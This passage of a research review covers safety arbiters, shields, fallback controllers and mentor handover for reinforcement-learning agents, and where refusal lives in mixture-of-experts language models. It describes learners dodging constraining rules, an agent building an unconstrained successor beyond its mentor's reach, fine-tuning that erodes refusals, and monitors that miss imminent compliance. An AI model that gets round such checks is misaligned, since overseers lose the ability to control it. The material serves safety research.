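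However, strict priority lets Caution decide even when its values barely differ. On the empty pavement, where Caution values Through, Around and Wait at 0.90, 0.91 and 0.90, the robot takes a detour to gain 0.01, although nobody is in its way. Learned values almost never tie exactly, so Deliver would almost never influence the robot.

### Safe enough

A lower-ranked objective has more influence if the higher-ranked one is capped at a level that is good enough. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a donkey standing between two plates of food. If it goes to one plate, a thief may take the other, but if it refuses to risk either plate, it will starve. In their compromise, the donkey eats enough to survive and, subject to that, loses as few plates as possible. Food beyond the survival level adds nothing to the first score, so many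 policies tie on it and can be ranked by the second objective.

Suppose two policies have scores u and v, and the first objective has a threshold τ. Policy u is better if

min(u₁, τ) > min(v₁, τ), or if these are equal and u₂ > v₂

An arbiter can apply the same rule to the actions in a single state. With a threshold of 0.5 on Caution's values, Around (0.6) and Wait (0.9) are both safe enough, and Deliver's values then select Around. The next table shows what happens when the reward scales change:

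| Change | Actions that reach Caution's threshold | Robot's action |
|---|---|---|
| None | Around, Wait | Around |
| Deliver's values × 10 | Around, Wait | Around |
| Caution's values ÷ 10 | None | Depends on the fallback rule |
| Caution's values × 10 | Through, Around, Wait | Through |

Deliver's scale no longer matters, but Caution's matters a great deal. The last row shows the more dangerous error. If a robot stops at every crowd, someone will soon get annoyed and investigate, but people are less likely to notice a problem with a robot that goes through every crowd, because its parcels arrive early. The guarantee therefore depends on the safety module's calibration. A value of 0.5 has to mean an acceptable risk in every state, and must still mean that after any retraining.

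If no action reaches the threshold, the formula above picks the action with the highest value for Caution, which is Wait. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) uses the same fallback. It works as long as Caution still ranks the actions correctly. A designer could instead make the robot stop whenever no action reaches the threshold, but stopping would be the worst choice for Brooks's track-inspection robot when a train is coming.

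Balogh also explains why a veto is stronger than a discount. Suppose a harmful action has an acceptability score of 0.2 and a harmless one has a score of 1. If the agent multiplies each score by the reward it expects from that action, a harmful action worth 20 beats a harmless one worth 3, by 4 to 3. Any positive multiplier has this weakness, because a large enough reward can make up for it. A fixed penalty is enough only if the agent's possible rewards have a known upper limit. A veto on any action scoring below 0.5 rules out the harmful action, however large its expected reward.

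The score also has to account for future harm. In Balogh's simulated world, someone asks for water, which may be clean or poisoned, and the agent must help within two steps. If the water is poisoned, the agent can hand it over, swap it for clean water, or carry on with its own task. Carrying on harms nobody on the current step, so it gets the maximum score of 1 if only immediate harm counts. Balogh's forward-looking score for it is only 0.2, because it leaves too little time to swap the water and then serve it. Only the swap passes the veto. In tests across 486 episodes, networks with the forward-looking veto caused no avoidable harm, while networks without the lookahead caused some. These worlds are tiny (27 kinds of situation and action cover the whole water world), and the guarantee assumes a correct model of what each action leads to.

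### What the agent has learned by the end of training

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that agents can learn strict priorities by trial and error. Their motivating example is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which are difficult to write as a single reward without sometimes giving the robot a reason to break a higher law to follow a lower one.

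Their arbiter starts with all the available actions, A₀, and shortens the list one objective at a time:

Aᵢ = { a in Aᵢ₋₁ : Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, b) − τ }

The maximum is over the actions b still on the list. τ is now a tolerance, meaning how far an action can fall short of the best and stay on the list. At the crowd, a tolerance of 0.35 for Caution would keep every action worth at least 0.55, so the robot would go around.

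A tolerance is set relative to the best achievable result, while a threshold is a fixed value. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) give the example of asking to arrive at most 20% later than the fastest possible time, rather than within 30 minutes. With a tolerance, the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is achievable. But if every action is dangerous, the arbiter will still accept those that are nearly as safe as the least dangerous one.

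Tolerances are also hard to calibrate, because whether 0.35 is a lot or a little depends on Caution's scale. Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer who doesn't know the scale could set the tolerance as a proportion of the highest value. A tolerance of 40% would keep Around on the list even if all of Caution's values were ten times smaller. But a proportional tolerance doesn't correct for a shift in Caution's zero point. If a steady bonus added 10 to all three values, they would be 10.1, 10.6 and 10.9, and all would pass.

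Skalse and colleagues prove that the agent converges to a policy that is best for the first objective and, among such policies, best for the second, and so on. The proof needs finite sets of states and actions, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and a tolerance smaller than the gap between any two actions' values. They call this last condition "quite strong", since the designer usually can't know the gaps beforehand. (As printed, it also rules out exact ties, which are the only cases where a lower objective matters under such a small tolerance. It presumably means the smallest gap that isn't zero.)

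The guarantee is weaker for larger tolerances. The agent's long-run total on the first objective falls short of the best possible by at most τ/(1 − γ). Because small concessions at each step can add up, a tolerance of 0.1 with γ at 0.9 allows a total shortfall of up to 1, more than the difference between going through the crowd and waiting.

The convergence theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, including the unsafe ones. Skalse and colleagues state that their methods do not keep the agent safe while it learns. The methods produce a safe policy only at the end of training, so the agent can acceptably be trained this way in a simulator but not on a real pavement.

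Skalse and colleagues ran each method ten times on each task, and their results show two ways lexicographic priority can disappoint. In a grid with unsafe squares and occasional random moves, one lexicographic agent was the safest of all the methods tested but earned no reward. Two other lexicographic agents were about as safe as most of the competing methods and earned the most reward, so the failure came from one learning method and not from lexicographic priority in general. In another task, the agent had to drive through a busy junction. Every method crashed about as often as a random driver, yet the agents still learned to collect more reward for reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but it is worrying when the objective is safety, because an agent that cannot learn to avoid collisions still gets better at everything else.

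### Why thresholds can fail one step at a time

The donkey compares whole policies, while an arbiter compares actions one step at a time. When objectives have thresholds, the two methods can lead to different choices. In a 2004 correction, Gábor and colleagues acknowledge that cutting off the value at each step is only an approximation and may miss the best solution to the original problem. Tercan and Prabhu trace the difficulty to the Bellman equation. Q-learning depends on this equation, which relates a state's value to the next state's value. It does not hold for thresholded objectives, so thresholded Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge.

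One failure, which Vamplew and colleagues found in earlier work, occurs when rewards or penalties for the first objective accumulate along the way, as they do for many safety goals. A Q-value covers only future rewards and penalties. Suppose a delivery robot may have at most two near misses per trip. After two near misses, a threshold on Caution's Q-value still permits actions expected to lead to two more, because the Q-value doesn't include the two that have already happened.

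Tercan and Prabhu found another failure in a small maze. The first objective is to reach a goal square, and the second is to avoid bad squares on the way. Suppose the goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the threshold is 1. Only the final step onto the goal has a value of 1, since discounting reduces the value of all earlier steps. The first objective is therefore never satisfied before the last step, and the agent ignores the bad squares. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 doesn't solve the problem. Within about six steps of the goal, any move that keeps the agent close enough to the goal meets the threshold, so the agent can wander there indefinitely without arriving. As with Laroche's attractors, the agent values an action by a future that it keeps putting off.

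Their alternative adjusts the policy directly, without Q-values. It improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and changes the direction of each update so that it should not harm higher-ranked objectives. This worked in both kinds of maze, but not reliably. When avoiding bad squares was the first priority, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded at least 90% of the time, compared with only 4 of 10 when reaching the goal came first.

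### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps danger out of the reward and gives it a separate cost. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance*, give the standard form:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and d is the limit. A common way to train such an agent is to use r − λc as the reward and adjust λ automatically, raising it while the average cost is over the limit and lowering it otherwise. Training therefore finds the weight λ for whatever limit the designer chooses. If someone multiplies Deliver's rewards by ten, λ can grow tenfold to compensate, but dividing the costs by ten makes the same limit allow ten times as much danger.

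The agent has no reason to be safer than the limit requires, whereas an agent with strict priorities reduces the cost as far as it can. The limit also applies to an average, so a policy that causes a serious collision on one trip in a hundred meets a limit of 0.01 collisions per trip. Some versions instead limit the probability that the cost exceeds a set amount. All versions normally settle the trade-off during training, so the finished agent may be a single policy with no separate safety module to override it.

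Early in training, before the agent has learned which actions are costly, λ offers little protection against any particular mistake. Huang and colleagues therefore add a teacher, trained beforehand in a simpler traffic simulation, that takes over from the learner when the immediate cost is too high. The cost measures how closely the car follows or precedes another vehicle:

c = max( 0, 1 − distance / (safe time gap × speed) )

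At 20 metres per second with a safe gap of two seconds, a distance of 30 metres gives a cost of 0.25. The takeover threshold adapts to the learner's recent safety record, so the teacher intervenes less as the learner improves.

In simulated lane changes, an agent using this method crashed 75% less often than one trained with a λ-weighted constraint, and drove 6.9% faster on average. The method also changed the learner's value estimates and reweighted its training data, so the takeovers may not explain all of the improvement. Huang and colleagues note that fixed or overly conservative intervention rules can stop the learner from exploring, and that frequent takeovers can leave it dependent on the controller that intervenes.

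### Shields

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield before training starts, so it can protect the agent from its first step onward. They build it from a safety rule and an abstraction. The rule is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, such as "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". The abstraction is a simplified model of everything the environment might do in response to each action.

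An algorithm then treats safety as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move that the model allows. It finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to another such state. The shield has to account for future states in this way. A car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge, so a rule that checked only whether the car was over the edge would trigger too late.

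Their example is a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or closed. The valve has to stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres. The learner decides the rest of the policy, such as when to fill the tank to save energy.

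A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing only unsafe choices. In the second case, the replacement depends on what the learner provides. If Deliver proposes only Through, the shield substitutes a safe action fixed in advance, which might be Wait. If Deliver ranks the actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, which is Around.

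Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields never allow a violation, always leave at least one action available, and block an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. These guarantees hold during and after training, however the learner works, but only if the real environment fits the model. If the tank has a leak that the model leaves out, they no longer apply. The shield only has to work in environments that match the model, so the construction counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent. Once an observation contradicts the model, the construction no longer requires the shield to block any action.

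A vague model can instead make the shield too restrictive. The shield blocks every action that could end badly according to the model, so if the model allows pedestrians to run in any direction at any moment, the shield might block every route near a crowd. The guarantee that some action is always available holds only if the agent starts in a state from which it can stay safe.

The shield has to stay on after training. When it replaces an unsafe choice, the designer can either punish the learner for that choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe choices. If the learner gets the replacement's reward, it has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, because proposing to go through the crowd earns as much as proposing the detour that the shield substitutes. Removing the shield from such an agent would be worse than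 never having used one. Learners can also find ways around rules that constrain them. Alcaraz (2026) calls this problem "norm avoidance" in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers faced a similar problem before they began to worry about learned policies, because complex software is hard to verify even when people write every line. As Crenshaw (2008) recounts, Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex, high-performance controller with a simple, high-assurance one. The complex controller normally runs the system, and switching logic hands control to the simple one when safety requires it. Slides on the paper, with the same title, cite the Boeing 777, whose flight control software has a sophisticated new controller and an older one based on the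 747's.

The switching logic only has to check that the simple controller could still recover from the state each command leads to, not whether the complex controller's commands are good ones. Suppose the delivery robot's fallback is to brake to a halt. At 2 metres per second, braking at 1 metre per second squared, it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. The switching logic can allow any command from Deliver as long as the nearest person will be more than 2 metres away at the next check, with some allowance for that person's own movement.

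*Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (2016) states that only the safety controller and the switching logic have to be verified. The complex controller needs no proof, so it can be a neural network. But if wet pavement halves the robot's braking power, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, and switching logic designed for dry weather will switch to the safety controller too late. Physical damage can have the same effect, since the safety controller was designed for an undamaged robot.

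A verified fallback can also be hard to build. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback with checks made while the system runs. These checks rely on a model of the system, so the model, rather than the fallback, must be shown to be correct.

### Golden handcuffs

All these designs need someone to specify what counts as unsafe. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) studies an agent that instead hands control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations. The mentor can be a person or a trusted policy. It has to know a safe action in each situation, but it doesn't have to recognise every dangerous action.

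The agent is an idealised learner that considers every computable description of the world and gives shorter descriptions more weight. Its real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its beliefs allow for rewards as low as −L, for some large L. After long experience of good rewards, it has, by its own estimate, little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. The name refers to "golden handcuffs", a term for pay that makes an employee reluctant to leave.

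At each step, the agent predicts its future value on the same scale as a single reward. If the prediction is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its predicted value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p, so control passes to the mentor once p reaches 2/(L + 1). If L is 999, a 0.2% chance is enough. The mentor also takes over at random for short periods so that the agent can learn from the mentor's actions.

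The first theorem concerns capability. It assumes that the real world is among the descriptions the agent considers and never gives a negative reward. Over T steps, the number of steps on which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's then grows more slowly than T, at a rate close to T^(2/3). This comparison excludes mentors that the agent almost never samples. The share of steps that the mentors control falls towards zero, though this can be slow. With γ at 0.9, the published schedule for random takeovers still gives the mentors about a fifth of the steps after a million steps, and about 3% after a billion.

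Handovers for safety have a fixed expected limit of

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w)

where w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true description of the world. For a world that takes only 100 bits to describe, with L at 999 and γ at 0.9, the limit is about 690,000 handovers. This is only an upper bound, but a person serving as the mentor would want to know about it.

The second theorem, on safety, relies on a measure of novelty. A moment is more novel if a randomly generated program that reads the history of events is more likely to stop at exactly that moment. "Stop the first time the robot enters a road" is a short program, so it has a relatively high chance of being generated, which makes the robot's first step into a road highly novel. For each such program, the agent's beliefs include a world that behaves like the real one until the program stops and then gives −L forever. No past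 experience can rule this world out. The theorem shows that if the current moment's novelty is at least C/(L + 1), where C is a constant, the predicted value is −1 or lower and the mentor acts.

It follows that if an event E can be recognised by a program of K bits, and

L ≥ 2^(K + C′)

for another constant C′, the agent will never cause E before a mentor has done so. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is, and the same guarantee covers every event that is simple enough. But each additional bit in the description doubles the L required, and a larger L makes the agent more timid. "A person gets hurt" may be a short phrase in English and a very long program.

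The protection also depends on the mentors' behaviour. If a mentor causes E, the event is no longer unprecedented, and after enough repetitions the theorem allows the agent to cause it too. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that mentors may inherit situations that other policies created, so even a careful mentor might have no safe action left. The agent also doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so if a simply described achievement is beyond all the mentors, the handcuffs prevent the agent from reaching it first. The agent might also build a successor without handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

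No computer can run this agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. Their result shows that a handover rule can have performance and safety guarantees without relying on a list of dangers. It is an open question whether a practical neural network could be made pessimistic in the right way.

### Continue, abort or fall

A fallback can be dangerous too. A robot halfway through a somersault, for example, can't simply stop. In *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave humanoid robots three separately trained policies for this situation. The main policy performs the flip. The abort policy abandons the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet, and the protective policy lets the robot fall but shields its head and hands.

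Two networks read the robot's recent sensor data and predict whether the main policy and the abort policy can each avoid a fall over the next second. The arbiter then applies a fixed rule 50 times a second:

1. Continue the flip if the main policy's predicted chance of avoiding a fall is above 0.2.
2. Otherwise, abort if the abort policy's predicted chance is above 0.87.
3. Otherwise, fall protectively.

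The robot can move down this list during a flip but never back up. Ju and colleagues tuned the threshold of 0.2 on saved simulations so that no more than 1% of attempts that would have stayed upright triggered a false alarm. They did not choose it as an acceptable level of risk, and like Caution's threshold, it can be interpreted only alongside the network that produces the values.

They tested the system on a simulated Unitree G1 robot doing front flips under random disturbances, and compared it with single policies:

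| Method | Flip completed | Head hit the ground | Robot fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy only | 62.1% | 27.7% | 37.9% |
| Main and abort policies | 59.6% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Main and protective policies | 59.6% | 2.0% | 40.4% |
| All three policies | 59.6% | 1.6% | 26.1% |
| Single policy with damage penalties | 61.9% | 24.0% | 37.9% |
| Single policy trained to copy ideal switching | 56.3% | 10.1% | 42.3% |

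The full system reduced head impacts by 94% but lowered the flip completion rate by 2.5 percentage points. It lost about 4% of the flips that the main policy would have completed, which is more than one might expect from the 1% false-alarm target.

It was also cautious in a way that led to more falls. With only the abort policy as a backup, the robot fell in 7.4% of attempts, compared with 26.1% for the full system. So in at least 18 of every 100 attempts, the full system ended in a fall when aborting would have kept the robot on its feet, but the robot's head hit the ground less often with the full system. Which version is safer depends on how much worse a blow to the head is than an ordinary fall, and the designer decides that by choosing the abort threshold.

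Ju and colleagues gave the single policies a fair chance. They tried eight weights for the damage penalties, and started training from the finished main policy because a policy trained from scratch learned to cheat on the flip or not attempt it. For the copying approach, they ran all the policies in simulation from each state that raised an alarm, and trained one network to imitate whichever policy succeeded. The table shows the version of this network with the fewest head impacts. Adding memory of earlier observations didn't close the gap. Ju and colleagues conclude that the single networks learned how to fall but not when to give up on the flip. This is good evidence for explicit switching in acrobatics, where the agent has about a second to decide and the alternatives are clear, but weaker evidence for tasks in which danger is harder to recognise.

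The results held in a small test on a real robot, the LimX Oli. In 18 side flips, some deliberately disturbed, the policy in control at the end achieved its own aim 15 times. When the researchers triggered the backups by hand, the abort policy landed the robot on its feet in 17 of 19 trials, and the protective policy kept the head and hands safe in 12 of 16. A backup that fails a quarter of the time is still useful for a robot that would otherwise land on its head, but it is far from the verified controller that Simplex requires.

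Ju and colleagues also used the system to supervise unfinished policies. They trained a new main policy from scratch and tested 16 versions saved during training. The backups protected the robot's head throughout without reducing the number of successful flips. The backup policies and the abort predictor stayed the same, since only the network that predicts the main policy's falls needs retraining when that policy changes.

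## Who decides in a mixture-of-experts model?

Most leading language models use a mixture of experts, in which a router acts somewhat like an arbiter. Researchers who have looked inside these models have mostly found that the experts are less neatly specialized than the name suggests, and don't resemble a committee in which one member might be in charge of safety.

### How a router chooses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, x, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer first uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from other tokens, and then applies a feed-forward network to each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that one feed-forward network with many. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard procedure:

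1. The router multiplies x by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a score hᵢ for each expert i.
2. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: gᵢ = exp(hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(hⱼ).
3. The router keeps the k experts with the highest probabilities, and only these run.
4. The layer adds up the selected experts' outputs, weighted by their probabilities: y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router keeps two:

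| Expert | Score | Probability | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 |

The last column shows the surviving weights after they are rescaled to add up to 1, an extra step that many models use. If expert 1 outputs 4 at some position in its list of numbers and expert 2 outputs −2, the layer's output there is 0.73 × 4 − 0.27 × 2, or about 2.4. Experts 3 and 4 don't run, so the model can have a huge number of parameters and still need little computation.

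An expert's influence can change abruptly. If expert 3's score rose from 0.5 to 1.1, its weight would jump from 0 to 0.29, and expert 2's weight would fall to 0.

Left alone, a router tends to collapse onto a few experts, as other learned selectors do. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty during training. A common one, which Google researchers introduced with the Switch Transformer in 2021, is

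N Σ fᵢPᵢ

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts and perfectly even use, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If every token goes to expert 1 with certainty, it is 4.

Some newer models instead adjust the scores directly. *GC-MoE K3* (2026) describes the router in one of them, Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each expert gets a score between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other experts' scores. The router adds a correction, called a bias, to each score and picks the experts with the highest totals, but it calculates their weights from the original scores. In the four-expert example, the scores would be 0.88, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.27. If expert 3 had been idle and received a bias of 0.15, its total of 0.77 would beat expert 2's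 0.73. Experts 1 and 3 would then run, with weights of 0.59 and 0.41.

So an expert may run partly because it has been underused, a reason unrelated to the text. In the delivery robot, this would be like letting Caution steer because it hadn't steered recently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes further in its first few layers, where a fixed formula assigns experts based on the token's identity, so the same word fragment always goes to the same experts, whatever the sentence means.

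### From vowels to 896 experts

The idea dates from *Adaptive mixtures of local experts*, a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues. Their system learned to tell vowels apart with several small networks and a gating network that learned which of them should handle each case.

Jacobs and colleagues measured the system's error by comparing each expert's answer with the target separately, which pushed each expert to handle some of the cases alone. Training on the experts' blended answer would have made them depend on one another. For example, if the right answer is 10 and two experts with equal weight answer 6 and 14, the blend is exactly right even though each expert is off by 4.

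Today's language models train on the blended output of their experts. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) describes a related shift. In classical mixtures, each expert handled a region of the input. Modern ones route each token inside the network, using representations that earlier layers have transformed.

The number of experts has grown quickly:

| Model | Experts to choose from in each layer | Chosen for each token |
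|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 128 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 | 384 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 |

*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the use of smaller experts to DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 design that split large experts into small ones so that the router could combine more of them with the same amount of computation. *Tying the Loop* (2026) attributes gains in quality to these richer combinations. DeepSeekMoE also added shared experts, which process every token and hold knowledge that all tokens need. Among later models, Kimi K3 has two shared experts in each layer and Qwen3-235B has none.

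According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them, or just under 4%, for each token. In each layer, its router can choose about 7 × 10³³ different sets of 16 experts, compared with 28 different pairs for Mixtral's router.

### Are the experts modules?

The experts in a language model are not modules in the sense used for robots and game-playing agents.

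Deliver and Caution learn from different rewards, so they can rank the same outcomes differently. The experts in a language model all learn from one training loss, which measures the error in the model's final output. An expert has no reward of its own, so it has no equivalent of a W-value to measure what it would lose if the router left it out.

Control also passes between experts too often for any one of them to carry out a plan alone. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 93 layers, one of which has no experts to choose from. In each of the other 92, the router selects 16 experts afresh for every token. That makes 1,472 selections per token, or about 736,000 for a 500-token answer.

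No single expert determines the output. The layer adds the experts' blended result to a running representation that attention and all earlier layers also contribute to. The model turns this representation into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. In the terms used for robots, an expert makes a small adjustment to a calculation rather than proposing an action.

*Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tested a design with no router, in which each expert calculates whether it should run, a little like bidding. In models with fewer than 100 million parameters, this design predicted text better than a standard mixture, with a perplexity of 28.3 against 31.2 (lower is better). But the experts still share one loss, so removing the router doesn't turn them into modules with separate objectives.

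DeepSeek-V4's developers also use the word "expert" for something much closer to a module. They trained separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with rewards designed for its area, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. These specialists had different goals, but the developers settled any conflicts between them in training. The finished model doesn't consult the specialists, and its internal experts are a different set of networks.

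Competing circuits might form in a network even when all its parts are trained on a shared loss, and even when it has no experts. But because the experts share a loss, the division into experts doesn't indicate where those circuits would be.

### What do experts specialise in?

Researchers have long disagreed about what experts specialise in, according to *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026). Some think that experts specialise in broad subjects such as biology or coding, while others think that they mostly respond to surface features such as grammar. The paper concludes that experts do narrow jobs, often within one subject. In its examples, experts in early layers tend to join parts of words, those in middle layers handle syntax, those in deeper layers retrieve knowledge about a subject, and those in the last layers enforce formatting.

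Accounts of expert specialisation differ even for a single model, Mixtral. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* reports that Mixtral's experts specialise in language families and in code as opposed to ordinary prose. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, summarises the original Mixtral paper as finding that routing follows syntax more than subject. Siddiky's account seems more reliable, because Mixtral's developers measured little specialisation by subject, apart from a mild deviation on mathematics.

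Lasy and colleagues tested whether each expert has one coherent subject. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. For each expert, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it. They sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single subject, all 20 features should fall into one group. On average they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in OLMoE, a smaller open model. Twenty features picked at random would fall into about 16.6 groups.

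Fifty groups divide the material finely enough that even an expert on medicine might cover several. Still, each expert's groups look more like a random assortment than a single field. Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that unrelated topics seldom come up together, so one expert can handle several with little interference. The other is that load balancing may push related tokens apart. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty for uneven use forces the router to spread each subject over many experts.

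Routing is still partly intelligible. Lasy and colleagues used the predictive features to write a plain-language description of each expert, then asked a language model to use that description to predict when the expert would run. For gpt-oss-20b, their descriptions scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for descriptions based on which tokens the expert usually receives. Their descriptions still miss a good deal.

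How much experts specialise also varies from model to model. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared routing for Hebrew and English. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of the experts were used measurably more for one language than the other, against about a quarter in a Nemotron model. *MoE Lens* (2026) found some specialisation by subject, but also that the predictions depended mostly on a small set of experts.

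The expert may be the wrong unit to study. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looked at individual neurons, the small computing units inside each expert, and found that those specialising in a subject are spread unevenly over several experts. This could explain why routing is related to subject even though no expert has a clear subject of its own.

### Where does refusal happen?

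Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. If a few experts produced the refusals, those experts would be the closest thing in the model to a safety module, and an overseer could check whether the router activated them.

In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) recorded which expert ranked first in each layer of gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE for the last five tokens of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests. In gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, most experts came first about equally often for both kinds of request, but a few came first much more often for one kind than the other. In Mixtral, the differences were spread more evenly across experts.

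The table reports this spread as entropy, which is higher when the differences are less concentrated. The figures are for models without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

| | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE | Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer (chosen per token) | 32 (4) | 64 (8) | 8 (2) |
| Entropy, top-ranked expert only | 1.42 | 1.66 | 3.17 |
| Entropy, all chosen experts | 2.20 | 2.80 | 3.15 |

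Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral's experts have to be generalists because each layer has only eight large ones. Siddiky's small study of 10 harmful and 10 harmless requests is consistent with that. Mixtral has 256 experts across its layers, and it took 174 of them to account for 80% of the routing on harmful requests and 176 on harmless ones.

The models differ less in the last row, which counts every expert that ran. When the system prompt included general safety guidelines, OLMoE and Mixtral tied at 3.15. Looking only at the top-ranked expert is misleading because the others often matter nearly as much. In gpt-oss-20b, the top-ranked expert has only about 1.1 times the weight of the fourth. The four chosen experts together hold about 15% of the router's probability, barely more than the 12.5% they would hold if the router gave every expert equal probability.

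Marbut and colleagues also compared refusal signals in whole layers with those in the experts' outputs. Some of the signal bypassed the experts, so it may have come from attention or from the representation carried over from earlier layers. More of it seemed to lie outside the experts when a system prompt told the model to be safe. The researchers suggest that experts may store the refusals learned in training while attention applies the instructions in the prompt, but they did not test this directly.

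The experts that the router favoured for harmful requests were also not reliably the ones whose outputs mattered most for refusal. This may be because some experts help recognise a harmful request while others help produce the refusal. A monitor that tracked only the first kind could fail to detect that the model was about to comply.

### Fine-tuning can move the route

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on their own data. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, found that this changes how the router handles harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. They measured the change, which they call safety routing drift, with a standard formula for the difference between two sets of probabilities:

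D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the original model's router assigns to expert i, and qᵢ is the probability the fine-tuned model's router assigns to it. If two experts had probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.4 and 0.6 afterwards, the drift would be 0.33. If the probabilities didn't change, the drift would be zero.

In three models, drift and the share of harmful requests that got unsafe answers both grew during fine-tuning, and they grew more when the training data included harmful examples. The two were strongly correlated, but this is limited evidence that drift causes unsafe answers, because any two quantities that grow with training will be correlated.

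Their defence, SafeMoE, gives somewhat better evidence. It stores the original router's probabilities for 100 harmful requests. During fine-tuning, it regularly pauses the normal training to reduce the drift on those requests. This adds about 2% to the training time. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers after fine-tuning on data with some harmful examples:

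| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, summarising dialogue | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE, writing database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, writing database queries | 0 | 72 | 4 |

The models still learned their new tasks. OLMoE scored 48.9 on summaries with SafeMoE and 49.3 without it. The defence also worked on larger models, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 4.

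It is unclear whether the fixed routing itself preserved refusals. A router's probabilities depend on the representation it receives, so keeping them fixed for harmful requests also tends to keep the earlier layers from changing how they represent those requests. Either effect could have preserved refusals. The distinction hardly matters to a company that only wants a safe model, but it matters to anyone who wants to use routing as a warning signal.

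### Safety training can leave an unsafe expert uncorrected

Suppose expert 3 in the four-expert layer tends to produce dangerous answers. Safety training could correct expert 3 or change the router so that it sends harmful requests to other experts. Either change would reduce the training loss, and the model's answers would look equally safe in a test. But rerouting leaves expert 3 as unsafe as before, so a request that still reaches it may get a dangerous answer.

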